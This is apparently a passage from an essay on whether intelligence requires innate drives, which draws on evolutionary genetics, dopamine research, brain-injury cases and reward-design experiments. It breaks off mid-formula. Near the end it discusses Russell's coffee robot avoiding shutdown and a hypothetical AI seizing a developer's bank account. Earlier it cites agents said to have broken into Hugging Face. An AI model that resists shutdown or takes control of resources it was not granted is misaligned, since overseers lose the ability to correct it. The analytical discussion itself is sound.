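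Tooby and Cosmides argue that people differ genetically as much as they do because of parasites. Germs go through up to a million generations in one human lifetime, so they can adapt to the proteins of the person they live in. When a child's proteins differ from its parents', the germs have to adapt again. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, one each of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two. On this view, most genetic differences between people are like differences in building material, and the personality differences that come with them are mostly side effects.

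### Having a drive and having the same amount of it

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a complex mechanism that regulates aggression. They suppose that all humans have it, but that genetic differences left over from the fight against parasites have changed the point at which it switches on. Some people would then inherit a "shorter fuse" than others. The mechanism's being universal therefore doesn't limit how much people differ in how easily they lose their temper.

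Tooby and Cosmides' argument supports the claim that everyone has the drive, but not that it varies little between people. They explicitly leave room for quantitative differences, such as in how easily people become aggressive. A correlation between intelligence and aggression concerns differences of this kind.

A shared mechanism can even create differences between individuals. A female ant becomes a queen or a worker depending on what she eats, even if the genes are the same. Tooby and Cosmides think that most alternative strategies within a species work like this, with individuals adopting one in response to a cue from the environment or their assessment of the situation. If the wish for status works this way, two people with the same genes could develop very different ambitions because one grew up where ambition was rewarded.

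Sex is a more drastic case. Tooby and Cosmides treat males and females as two designs within one species, and argue that these designs do not come from separate sets of genes. LeCun and Zador's example of elephants fits this argument well, since males and females differ enormously in their drive to dominate but share nearly all their genes.

A mechanism of this kind could also link ambition to intelligence. Tooby and Cosmides suggest checking whether large, strong people are more aggressive and small, weak people more restrained, which would make sense if aggression were a strategy for those likely to win. Similarly, if people become more ambitious when they notice that they usually outthink others, intelligence and ambition will rise together. That correlation would come from a human mechanism for judging one's chances, which an AI system need not have.

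Tooby and Cosmides recognise one exception to the rule that selection uses up variation. Selection can preserve a trait that is more advantageous the rarer it is. The standard illustration, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, has "hawks", which escalate fights, and "doves", which retreat from them. Suppose two animals contest food worth 2 points, and losing a fight takes away 4 points. Doves average 1 point against each other, so a lone hawk among them does better by taking the full 2 every time. A lone dove among hawks gets nothing, which is still better than the 1 point that hawks lose on average against each other. With these numbers the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Selection of this kind, which biologists call balancing selection, indefinitely maintains differences in the willingness to fight.

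Tooby and Cosmides doubt that frequency-dependent selection accounts for much inherited difference in personality, because sexual reproduction would break up any set of genes that had to work together to produce an aggressive strategy. This objection is weaker for a drive that differs only in strength, since one person can be quicker to anger than another without any other trait having to differ. But Tooby and Cosmides also think that a single trait of this kind is less likely to be a strategy at all.

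### How much variation selection leaves behind

If selection uses up genetic variation, the traits that matter most for survival and reproduction should have the least of it left. Heritability seems to confirm this, since it is usually lower for fertility and other traits close to fitness (success in leaving descendants) than for body size. That would be good evidence that evolution has made hunger and fear much the same in everyone.

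But heritability is a fraction, and a fraction can be small because its denominator is large. Houle (1992), in *Comparing Evolvability and Variability of Quantitative Traits*, argued that it is almost always the wrong way to compare how readily traits can evolve, and that biologists should compare genetic variation with the average size of the trait. The two measures are

heritability = V_A / V_P

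evolvability = V_A / m²

where V_A is the variance that comes from the added-up effects of genes, V_P is the total variance and m is the average.

If a bird species has wings that average 100 mm, with an SD of 3 mm from genes and 4 mm from everything else, the heritability of wing length is 9/25, or 0.36, and its evolvability is 9/10,000, or 0.09 per cent. If a fish species lays 100 eggs on average, with an SD of 10 from genes and 20 from everything else, the heritability of egg number is only 0.2, but its evolvability is 1 per cent, about eleven times that of wing length. The fish have far more genetic variation in egg number than the birds have in wing length, but heritability is lower in the fish because other factors, such as food and weather, cause even more variation than genes do.

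Houle found this pattern in real data. The biologists Thomas Hansen and Christophe Pélabon and Houle repeated the comparison in *Heritability is not Evolvability* (2011), using 1,465 estimates from 157 later studies, and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the two measures. The table below gives their medians for the estimates that best isolate the additive effects of genes. The last column is the square root of evolvability, which expresses the typical genetic difference as a percentage of the average.

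| Type of trait | Estimates | Heritability | Evolvability | Genetic SD as share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 394 | 0.35 | 0.09% | 3% |
| Weights and volumes | 125 | 0.27 | 0.94% | 10% |
| Fertility, survival, timing of development | 149 | 0.16 | 0.95% | 10% |
| Behaviour | 44 | 0.26 | 1.93% | 14% |

The traits closest to fitness have the lowest heritability in the table but ten times the evolvability of lengths, so selection has not used up their variation. The contrast with body size depends, though, on whether size is measured by length or weight. An animal that is 3 per cent longer in every direction is about 9 per cent heavier, so weight will always look more variable than length. Fertility and survival are about as variable as weight, whereas the argument from selection predicts that they should be less variable.

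Behaviour has the highest figure of all, at 1.93 per cent (plus or minus 0.46), which counts against the view that evolution has made animals behave alike. However, the figure comes from only 44 estimates, its margin of error is wide, and not all the behaviours measured are drives.

One explanation for so much variation is that a trait like fertility depends on almost everything else in the body. Hansen and colleagues point out that mutations and the environment can disturb a trait with many interrelated parts in more places. Mutation also adds new variation while selection and chance remove it. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* estimates that mutation adds about 0.1 per cent heritability per generation. Neither explanation seems to be enough. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, biologists still lack an adequate account of why so much variation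 remains in traits associated with fitness. The variation does exist in wild animals, though. *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* cites a study of 19 wild bird and mammal populations that found substantial genetic variation in fitness itself.

None of these figures measures hunger, fear or ambition in people, but they show that a trait can be important to survival without being uniform. So even if evolution gave everyone a drive, it doesn't follow that the drive varies little.

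### Eating, and the animals that are missing

Variation in the drive to eat is restricted in a different way. Animals can differ a good deal in appetite, but those with no drive to eat die, so they are missing from any population we can observe. Mice without dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, show what such animals are like.

To make such mice, Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled the gene for an enzyme that cells need to produce dopamine. Other cells need the same enzyme to produce noradrenaline, a different signalling chemical, so they restored the gene in those cells only. The mice were born in the expected numbers, but after a few weeks they became inactive and stopped feeding. Their dopamine cells and those cells' connections to the rest of the brain still looked normal. Zhou and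 Palmiter then injected L-DOPA, which the missing enzyme would have produced and which the brain turns into dopamine. Within minutes the mice were moving and eating more than ordinary mice, and with continued injections they grew almost normally.

Dopamine-deficient mice die at about three weeks if untreated (Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues, 1999, *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*). A daily dose of L-DOPA keeps them alive and restores movement and feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can study the same animal with and without dopamine (Palmiter, 2008, *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*).

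Mice without dopamine fail to eat even when their bodies have detected a need for food. For *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), researchers gave mice insulin, or a substance that blocks the use of glucose, to starve their cells of sugar. The mice without dopamine adjusted their blood sugar normally but did not eat, while ordinary mice did.

It is less certain whether they had stopped wanting food. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* describes mice that had gone up to 72 hours without L-DOPA. Over six hours, they went to feed about as often as ordinary mice and for about as long, with no statistically significant difference in either. They ate less in total, and the researchers had to give them a soft gel because dopamine-deficient mice struggle with hard pellets. The researchers concluded that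 the mice had not lost the motivation to eat. If so, at least part of what looks like missing hunger is difficulty with moving and chewing. Zhou and Palmiter had themselves found dopamine essential for both movement and feeding, and when an animal can hardly move, its behavior is weak evidence of what it wants.

A correlation can be very misleading when the sample leaves out the bottom of the range, as research on mice shows. Mice with no dopamine starve, but *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, a review of research on the brain's reward system, reports that restoring dopamine in one part of the brain, the striatum, to 10 per cent of its normal level was enough for normal feeding. Among mice between that level and the normal one, dopamine probably predicts very little about how much they eat. A researcher who measured only healthy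 mice could therefore find a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that dopamine has nothing to do with eating. The range-restriction formula would not correct this error, because it assumes a straight-line relation and this one is far from straight.

For eating, the premise is right in one respect. Healthy animals differ in appetite, but none is close to having no drive to eat, so studying them can't show what a mind without that drive would be like. Avoiding harm is probably similar, since an animal indifferent to every danger wouldn't last long. People differ widely in what frightens them. Some climb cliffs for fun and others won't go up a ladder, but nearly everyone will get out of the way of a car.

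### Ambition

Ambition has no such minimum. A person who has never wanted to be in charge of anything can still live a long life and have many children. People with almost no ambition are therefore common enough to appear in any large study, and so are people who have spent their lives seeking high office. LeCun himself accepts that people differ in this way.

Inherited differences account for part of the variation in drive. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If identical twins correlated at 0.45 on a test of ambition and fraternal twins at 0.25, doubling the gap would give a heritability of 0.4. The method assumes that identical twins are not raised more alike than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait.

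Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, describe personality traits and intelligence as substantially heritable, like all human individual differences. They think the evidence on personality fits balancing selection, probably helped by people seeking out or creating surroundings that suit them. A bold person and a cautious one can both do well if they choose different lives. Lars Penke had favoured the same explanation in a 2007 article with Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller. Tooby and Cosmides would attribute most of those differences to side effects and noise. This dispute hardly affects the premise, because both sides accept that the differences exist.

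A heritability of 0.4 doesn't show that people differ a lot in ambition. It would also be 0.4 if everybody were nearly identical and genes accounted for 40 per cent of the tiny differences between them. Evolvability can't show how much people differ either, because it scales genetic variation by the trait's average, which makes sense only for traits with a true zero, such as length or number of eggs. A questionnaire on ambition has no true zero, so someone who scores 20 is not half as ambitious as someone who scores 40. Researchers can rank people by ambition, but they can't say what fraction of all possible ambition the human range covers.

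A machine could therefore pursue distant goals more single-mindedly than any person ever has, and human data would not show how that relates to intelligence. But some people have little ambition, so the worry behind the objection, that everyone studied is strongly driven, is false for that trait. If a good study found no correlation between intelligence and the wish to dominate, LeCun's critics could not dismiss it by saying that people hardly differ in that wish.

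### Intelligence without self-starting

Even the least ambitious person in such a study gets hungry, gets bored and avoids pain. People come closest to lacking drives in a rare condition that the neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described as auto-activation deficit. It follows damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that depend heavily on dopamine. Left alone, these patients may sit for hours doing nothing, without seeming bored or unhappy. They can do things when asked, and their scores on intelligence tests are largely intact.

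These patients refute the claim that an intelligent mind must be a driven one. They are better evidence on this than the mice, because the mouse experiments measured feeding and movement, not how well the mice solved problems. The patients don't show how intelligence and drive are correlated in the general population, and there are far too few of them to change that correlation. They were also identified because they were strikingly inert, so their cases can't show how often brain damage affects both traits together.

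Intelligence tests also suit these patients unusually well, because the examiner asks the questions and waits for the answers, which supplies the push that the patients can't provide themselves. A good score shows that a patient can still solve problems when asked. Solving everyday problems is harder because the patient first has to notice them and decide to deal with them, and a patient who does nothing all day isn't doing that. Whether such a patient has kept all of their intelligence, or only the part that tests can measure, depends on how intelligence is defined.

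The patients had also acquired their intelligence before they were injured, learning to talk, read and reason while they had ordinary curiosity and appetites. Their condition shows that intelligence can survive the loss of drive, but not that it could have developed without drive. Mice that die at three weeks unless treated don't provide evidence of that either.

This gives some support to LeCun. In these patients, intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate, or to do much at all, as he and Zador would expect if goals come from somewhere other than intelligence. But the patients also act when someone gives them a task, and developers build AI agents to carry out tasks they are given. A patient tends to lapse into inactivity once the prompting stops, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face, by LeCun's account, kept going on an instruction alone.

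## Whether drives came before intelligence, and what follows

Patients with auto-activation deficit grew up with ordinary drives, became intelligent and then lost the drives. No known species became intelligent without already having drives. The objection's second premise, that animals sought food and fled danger long before any of them could reason, would explain this. Hunger and fear probably did come before reasoning, although the evidence is indirect. It is doubtful that ambition also came first.

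### Evidence about the order

Drives don't fossilize, so biologists have to infer their age from living animals. Fruit flies and mice both rely on dopamine when they learn which smells lead to food. Their last common ancestor lived more than 550 million years ago and probably had a nervous system no more elaborate than a small worm's. If both lines inherited the system from that ancestor, something like a drive to eat is far older than anything like reasoning. But the two lines may have evolved this use of dopamine separately, and insects also use another chemical, octopamine, for some of this learning. Estimates of when the ancestor lived differ by tens of millions of years, but the intelligence of apes, crows and octopuses is much more recent on any of them.

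Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, is heavily involved in human reasoning. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argued that the upper brainstem brings together an animal's motivation, its choice of target and its choice of action. One of his reasons is that mammals still behave purposively after experimenters remove their cortex, a finding that comes mostly from rats and cats. An informal reader comment by Nigel Pedersen on The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* is consistent with Merker's review. Pedersen wrote that such animals groom and feed so well that they are difficult to tell from intact ones, though this is less true of humans, who depend more on the cortex for walking.

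In children with hydranencephaly, fluid replaces almost all of the cortex, usually because a stroke or other illness destroyed it around the time of birth. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes a week Merker spent in Florida with families, observing their children, who were aged one to five and missing roughly 80 per cent of the brain. With full care, children with the condition can live for years, and their caregivers describe them as responsive and expressive. They are weaker evidence about drive than the animals, because other people feed them, so nobody can see whether they would look for food.

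These cases show that motivated behaviour can continue without a cortex, but they are weaker evidence about whether drives or intelligence came first. Fish have a counterpart to the cortex, so it isn't a late addition on top of an old emotional brain. Its great expansion in some mammals came late, when the brainstem already existed.

A rival view is that drives and abilities evolved together. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that pleasure and pain are not features of the physical world, so an animal has to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that help it reproduce. They argue that this "motivation system" must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. A liking for ripe fruit, for instance, is little use to an animal that can't tell ripe fruit from unripe.

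The rival view is convincing for the more complicated drives, which depend on mental abilities that hunger doesn't need. An animal can't want status until it can recognise individuals and remember who beat whom, so the wish for status can't be older than those abilities. Ambition, meaning a drive towards distant goals, needs some idea of a distant future.

The answer also depends on what counts as a drive and what counts as intelligence. Bacteria swim towards sugar without nerve cells. If that is a drive, drives came a few billion years before intelligence. If simple learning counts as intelligence, some very early animals may have had both drives and intelligence. But under any reasonable definitions, the search for food came before planning.

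### Genes set the reward, learning supplies the skill

Something similar happens in each animal's life. In an online discussion about AI, one participant said that evolution builds most of our motivations, and learning within a lifetime builds most of our intelligence. Another accepted this if "motivations" meant the innate standards that guide learning, not the goals an adult ends up with.

A child who touches a hot stove feels pain because of its genes, but it has to learn what stoves look like, which ones are hot and how to cook on them. Reinforcement learning researchers make the same distinction between primary rewards, such as a sweet taste, which are there from the start, and secondary rewards, such as a banknote, which a person or animal learns to value because they predict primary ones. The division isn't perfectly clean, since genes also build the machinery that does the learning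 and supply some skills almost ready-made, such as a newborn foal's ability to walk within hours.

Batali and Grundy argue that an animal that learns must have at least one unlearned way of evaluating its behaviour. If learning changes what the animal does, something has to evaluate whether the change was an improvement. If the animal learned how to evaluate, something else must have guided that learning, and so on until some evaluation is unlearned. This applies to any system that learns by trial and evaluation, whatever it is made of. The unlearned evaluation doesn't have to come from evolution, since a programmer can write it into a machine.

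The participants in the online discussion disagreed about how much of human drive is innate. One thought that revenge, pride, guilt and the wish for status each come from specific reactions that genes build into the brain. He argued that people pursue revenge even when it wrecks everything else they want, which one would not expect if they had merely worked out that a vengeful reputation is useful. He also pointed out that social drives differ enormously in strength between sociopaths, people with autism and everybody else, and that all these groups include clever and competent people.

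The other thought that a few simple drives are enough, mainly curiosity and a wish for "empowerment", the ability to affect what happens. He agreed that anger is innate, but thought that revenge comes from an angry person making plans. He also thought that people seek status because it gives them more control.

This matters for AI because the two accounts differ on where ambition comes from. If the wish for status needs its own genetic circuitry, a machine will lack it unless someone builds it in. If it grows out of curiosity, empowerment and experience, a machine that learns in the same general way might acquire it without anyone intending it to. Neither participant had evidence that settled the question.

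### Simulated creatures that inherit their goals

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simple simulation of evolution in which creatures inherit their goals and learn how to achieve them. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) explains in detail how the simulation worked.

The creatures move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places, and each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the creature can see and how much energy it has, and outputs a number for how good the situation is. Its settings never change during the creature's life. The action network chooses one of four directions to move in. At every step, the creature compares its current evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation has risen, the learning procedure makes the last action more likely in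 similar situations, and if it has fallen, less likely.

The genes contain all the settings of the evaluation network and the starting settings of the action network. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or meets a predator, and it reproduces once it has stored enough energy, with occasional mutations. Creatures whose goals led them to food left more descendants, though Ackley and Littman never defined a fitness score.

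One study compared populations that could both evolve and learn with populations that could do only one, and measured how long each lasted before it died out. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out far sooner. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning within a lifetime, as the two-level picture suggests.

In early generations, nearly all creatures had the same genes for evaluating nearness to food, while the genes for their initial behaviour varied. Unexpectedly, this pattern later reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation is that early creatures had to learn to approach food, which they could do only if being near food felt good, so selection removed any creature whose evaluation was wrong. Later creatures approached food from birth, so they no longer needed the evaluation and mutations in it did little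 harm. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined how strong it was.

If the explanation is right, a drive can decay while the behaviour it once produced continues. An observer who saw both early and late creatures heading for food might credit them all with the same hunger, even though the late ones pursued food mostly out of inherited habit.

The shift from learned to inherited behaviour is an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. In a simpler simulation, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave each simulated organism 20 connections. Genes could fix each connection as present or absent, or leave it to be learned. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements worked. An organism with ten connections already correct and ten left open had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the answer with each guess,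 and about a 62 per cent chance over its 1,000 guesses. Organisms that were nearly right therefore had an advantage over those that were far from the answer. Evolution produced organisms with all 20 connections correct from birth when they could learn, but never when they couldn't. Influence can therefore run in both directions between intelligence and inherited traits, which supports the view that the two evolved together.

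Ackley and Littman's simulation can't settle whether drives came before intelligence, because they gave every creature an evaluation network from the start. Batali and Grundy observe that the simulation also made evaluation easy, since the network directly received the creature's health and energy, which determined whether it lived and reproduced. To find out whether motivation could evolve when the useful signals were harder to find, they used abstract worlds with 16 possible situations and four actions. In one of them, the situation is a row of four binary digits, each action flips one digit, and fitness rises when exactly two digits are 1 and falls when three or four are. In some of these worlds, creatures evolved motivation systems accurate enough to guide learning, but in others the benefits of learning did not appear. The successful motivation systems were also distorted in consistent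 ways, and the distortions often improved the creatures' behaviour.

A more recent simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), also lets reward functions pass from parent to offspring with mutations. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. When food was scarcer and occasionally moved around, the creatures evolved smaller rewards for moving. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. This is further reason to doubt that evolution fixes every drive at one strong level, since a drive's stability seems to depend on how much it matters for survival.

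### When the best built-in reward is not the true objective

A distorted motive can be better than an accurate one, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They separated the fitness function, which scores a whole life, from the reward function, which produces the rewards a creature feels from moment to moment and learns from. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two as one. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness for a given learner in a given range of environments.

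In their first experiment, a creature lives for 75,000 time steps in a space of 36 squares that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners differ from life to life. The creature gains a point of fitness each time it eats. Drinking earns nothing, but the creature can't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at every step.

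Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and kept the one that produced the most eating, rather than simulating a population evolving. A creature whose only reward was for eating did very badly. The best reward function also penalized thirst by 0.04, giving a hungry creature −0.01 when it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 when it was. Somewhat larger and smaller penalties did worse, and when the reward for having drunk was too large, the creature spent its life near the water and ate too little.

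The creature therefore did best with a thirst drive, although drinking had no value in itself. Given unlimited time, it could have learned that it had to drink first even if only eating was rewarded. The built-in thirst saved it from having to learn this, but it still had to learn in each life where the water was.

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and the creature had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly less unpleasant than other things a hungry creature could do. The creature opened the empty boxes for no benefit, but when food appeared, it had already learned how to open them. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

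In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a designer can have reason to give a machine goals that differ from the designer's own, because all practical machines have limits and a different goal can compensate for them. Their main example is a simulated bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and a worm may be up to eight steps away.

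When a bird that looks three steps ahead has no worm within three steps, all its options look equally good and it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for doing something in a particular place that it hadn't done there recently:

reward = a × (ate a worm) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The second bracket is 0 if the bird did so on the previous step and 0.9 if it did so ten steps ago. This makes the bird explore systematically. A bird with the best mixture sometimes did as well as one that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for worms.

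The benefit depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. A bird that didn't plan at all acted randomly whatever its rewards were, and one that could plan eight or more steps did perfectly with the worm reward alone. In between, the extra reward helped a great deal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal other than the designer's. But *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper in this line of research, notes that all learners in practice have limited computation, data and ways of representing the world.

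In the next experiment, the bird could now plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it was standing on it. The table gives worms per step, and the last column multiplies this by the 200,000 steps in each trial.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Reward for worms only | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Best mixture of rewards | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
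| Remembers where it has already looked | 0.1153 | 23,100 |

The bird that cared only about worms did far worse than one with no plan, presumably because it got stuck repeating the same moves. In the best mixture, the weight on novelty was nearly seven times the weight on worms (0.989 against 0.147), and curiosity served mainly to make up for a bad memory.

In another experiment, the bird couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart, so it kept failing to find its way through. The best reward function penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions were poor. This gave it something like a fear of the dark, and it took a longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 without the penalty and 0.0903 for the best possible route. This reward function also worked well in a different room with a strong fan.

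These models make it less surprising that people want many things that don't directly help them reproduce. They also suggest that a drive may be most useful at middling levels of intelligence. Comparing simple planners with slightly better ones could therefore show the useful amount of curiosity rising, while comparing good planners with excellent ones could show it falling.

But the models can't show whether intelligence needs a drive of any kind, because every agent in them has a reward function. The nearest thing to an exception is in the dark room experiment, where Sorg and colleagues also tested the same planner with all its rewards set to zero. It could plan as far ahead as before, but every action was worth the same, so it moved at random and found 0.0044 worms per step.

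### The missing case

If every intelligent animal is descended from driven ancestors and none has lost its drives, then no animal is intelligent without drive. This could be because intelligence depends on drive, or because no species had the opportunity to evolve intelligence without it.

A similar problem arises with feathers and flight. Feathers evolved before bird flight, since some dinosaurs that couldn't fly had them. All flying birds have feathers and descend from feathered ancestors, so someone who knew only about birds couldn't tell whether flight requires feathers or birds simply inherited them. Bats fly without feathers, so flight doesn't require them. Nobody has found the comparable case for intelligence, an intelligent animal without drives.

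Intelligence seems to have increased separately in apes, elephants, whales, crows and octopuses. If intelligence requires drive, all five were certain to have drives. If it doesn't, suppose that each had a chance q of losing its drives as it became more intelligent. The chance that all five would still have them is then (1 − q)⁵. If q is one half, that chance is 1 in 32, and finding drives in all five would be strong evidence that intelligence requires drive. If q is zero, the chance is 1, and the finding is no evidence.

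There is good reason to think q is close to zero. An animal with no drive to eat starves, as the mice without dopamine did, so selection removes such animals however intelligent they are. The fact that five intelligent groups all have drives is therefore almost no evidence that intelligence requires them, or that it doesn't.

This calculation doesn't depend on which came first. If drives and intelligence evolved together, as Batali and Grundy's view suggests, there would still be no intelligent animal without drives. Because no lineage had the chance to become intelligent without drives, the second premise is less important to the objection than it looks, and doubts about dates don't weaken the conclusion.

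Even if it were certain which came first, that would not settle much, because the order in which traits appeared doesn't determine how they depend on each other now. Animals were eating long before they had teeth, yet a wolf that loses its teeth may starve, so an older trait can come to depend on a newer one. Human drives may have come to depend on intelligence in the same way. People feed themselves by shopping, cooking and earning money, and hunger without intelligence would accomplish little. Intelligence can also act against drives, as when people take drugs to suppress their appetite.

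The missing-case argument is also limited because it applies only to having no drives at all, and animals with different amounts of a particular drive do exist. Male chimpanzees compete fiercely for rank, while female Asian elephants, according to LeCun and Zador, live together without clear hierarchies. Such comparisons may be informative about dominance in animals, and the argument is no reason to ignore them.

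Any good reason to think that intelligence requires drive must therefore come from how learning works. One participant in the online discussion argued that a system could reach human-level learning only if it was curious or wanted to control its surroundings, because a video game awards points every few seconds but the real world rarely gives such clear feedback. The experiments with the bird give this some support for learners that have to find things out by acting. They are less relevant to systems that learn in other ways. Language models, for example, learn to predict text before anyone trains them to complete tasks, and they may not need drive to become intelligent.

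### Self-preservation that is built in and self-preservation that is reasoned out

The missing-case argument is about innate drives. Self-preservation can also come from reasoning about another goal, as in Russell's coffee problem, where a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

The participants in the online discussion considered two ways a person might come to avoid death. Evolution might give people a liking for being alive, or people might notice that dying would interfere with their plans. The participants ended up agreeing that avoiding death is mostly learned, because babies have no idea what death is. Avoiding injury is a better example of behavior that is partly built in. People avoid injury because it hurts, and also because it would interfere with their plans, as when a footballer turns down a skiing trip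 in the week before a big match.

The two kinds behave differently. Pain is unpleasant even when it serves a person's aims, so someone who wants a vaccination may still flinch from the needle. The footballer's caution lasts only as long as the reason for it, and after the match he may go skiing. LeCun's remark that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself after delivery correctly describes this second kind.

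Pain avoidance and reasoned caution should also relate differently to intelligence. An animal doesn't need foresight to pull away from something painful. Reasoned caution, like any instrumental goal, depends on how far ahead an agent can see, so a planner that looks three steps ahead will ignore a threat ten steps away.

Human data mix the effects of drives with those of intelligence. Suppose a study found that intelligent people take fewer risks with their health. The correlation would be the same whether they had stronger fears or were better at foreseeing the consequences of, say, smoking. The first explanation would have little bearing on a machine that lacks those fears, but the second might apply to any machine that has something to lose by being damaged.

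The participant who thought that social drives need their own circuitry gave an example of how a machine could have something to lose. A developer who wants to get rich builds an AI with two built-in rewards, one for learning new things and one for increases in her bank balance, which no animal has ever had a drive to increase. The other participant thought that once such a system was more capable than people, its best strategy would tend to involve taking control of the account. Like Russell's robot, the system would not need a built-in fear of being switched off.

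## How training shapes capability and goal pursuit

In the bank-balance example, the developer chooses the rewards first and the system then learns to earn them, much as an animal is born hungry and learns where the food is. Developers of language models work in the opposite order, first training the model on text with no task to finish and then rewarding it for getting things done. The objection's third premise is that AI training has neither of the features that make evolved minds a poor sample, namely that they all have strong drives and that those drives came before intelligence. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023.

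### Pretraining

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts one token after another. For each prediction, the training procedure computes a penalty called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The procedure then changes the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

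The model's predictions have no effect on what it reads next, because the text is already written. It can't ask a question, skip a hard page or make the next one easier, so this training procedure can't reward it for doing so. By contrast, what an animal learns depends on where it goes and what it tries.

Capability still grows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the average loss of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity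 As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the lower loss explains the mathematical results, since everything else about the models was improving too.

Older models are clearer evidence. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to predict text, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It acquired this ability before anyone rewarded it for reaching a goal, whereas in animals drives come first. Such a model comes closer than any animal to having intelligence without drive.

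GPT-3 is an imperfect example. It was far less capable than a person at most things, and it learned from text by people who had drives. It could continue a burglar's planning if given the start of a story about a robbery. Barak similarly wrote that GPT is not an agent but can "play one on TV" if its prompt asks for that. How much human motivation a model picks up from human writing is a separate question. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who argued with Barak in the comments on his post, thought that unlimited training on prediction would eventually produce agency too, especially if the text included records of what earlier models had done.

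### The later stages

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Natural selection gave animals strong innate drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, as well as fear, anger and curiosity. Language models get most of their information from imitating human text during pretraining. Developers then reward behaviour through reinforcement learning, which gives models what he calls an "innate urge to guess at the underlying environment/task" and so collect the reward. Companies also test versions on large numbers of users and favour those that people use most, which he thinks makes models crave approval.

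Karpathy adds that an animal can die from failing at a single task, so evolution pushes animals towards general ability. A model doesn't die if it can't count the letters in a word, and its abilities are much more uneven.

Karpathy does not list survival among the pressures on language models, which supports the third premise. But he uses "urge" and "crave", which are words for motivation. If he means them literally, training does give models drives, though different ones from those evolution produced. If he means them loosely, they describe goal pursuit that comes from trained habit.

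Training on tasks is the stage that bears most directly on goal pursuit. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how developers train agents to program by taking a software project with a missing feature, making a thousand identical copies and setting an agent to work on each. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that millions of tasks with checkable results will give models general problem-solving skills. His example of such a skill is making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, so the companies are treating persistence as part of capability.

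Some tasks are much harder to practise in this way. A thousand agents can't all rehearse the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, so developers have to build imitation websites. Patel thinks this helps to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. Their persistence may also be uneven, strong in programming and weaker elsewhere, whereas hunger drives an animal in any setting.

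### One reward for skill and persistence

The basic rule for this kind of training is the policy gradient. After each attempt, the procedure changes the weights by

Δw = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a)

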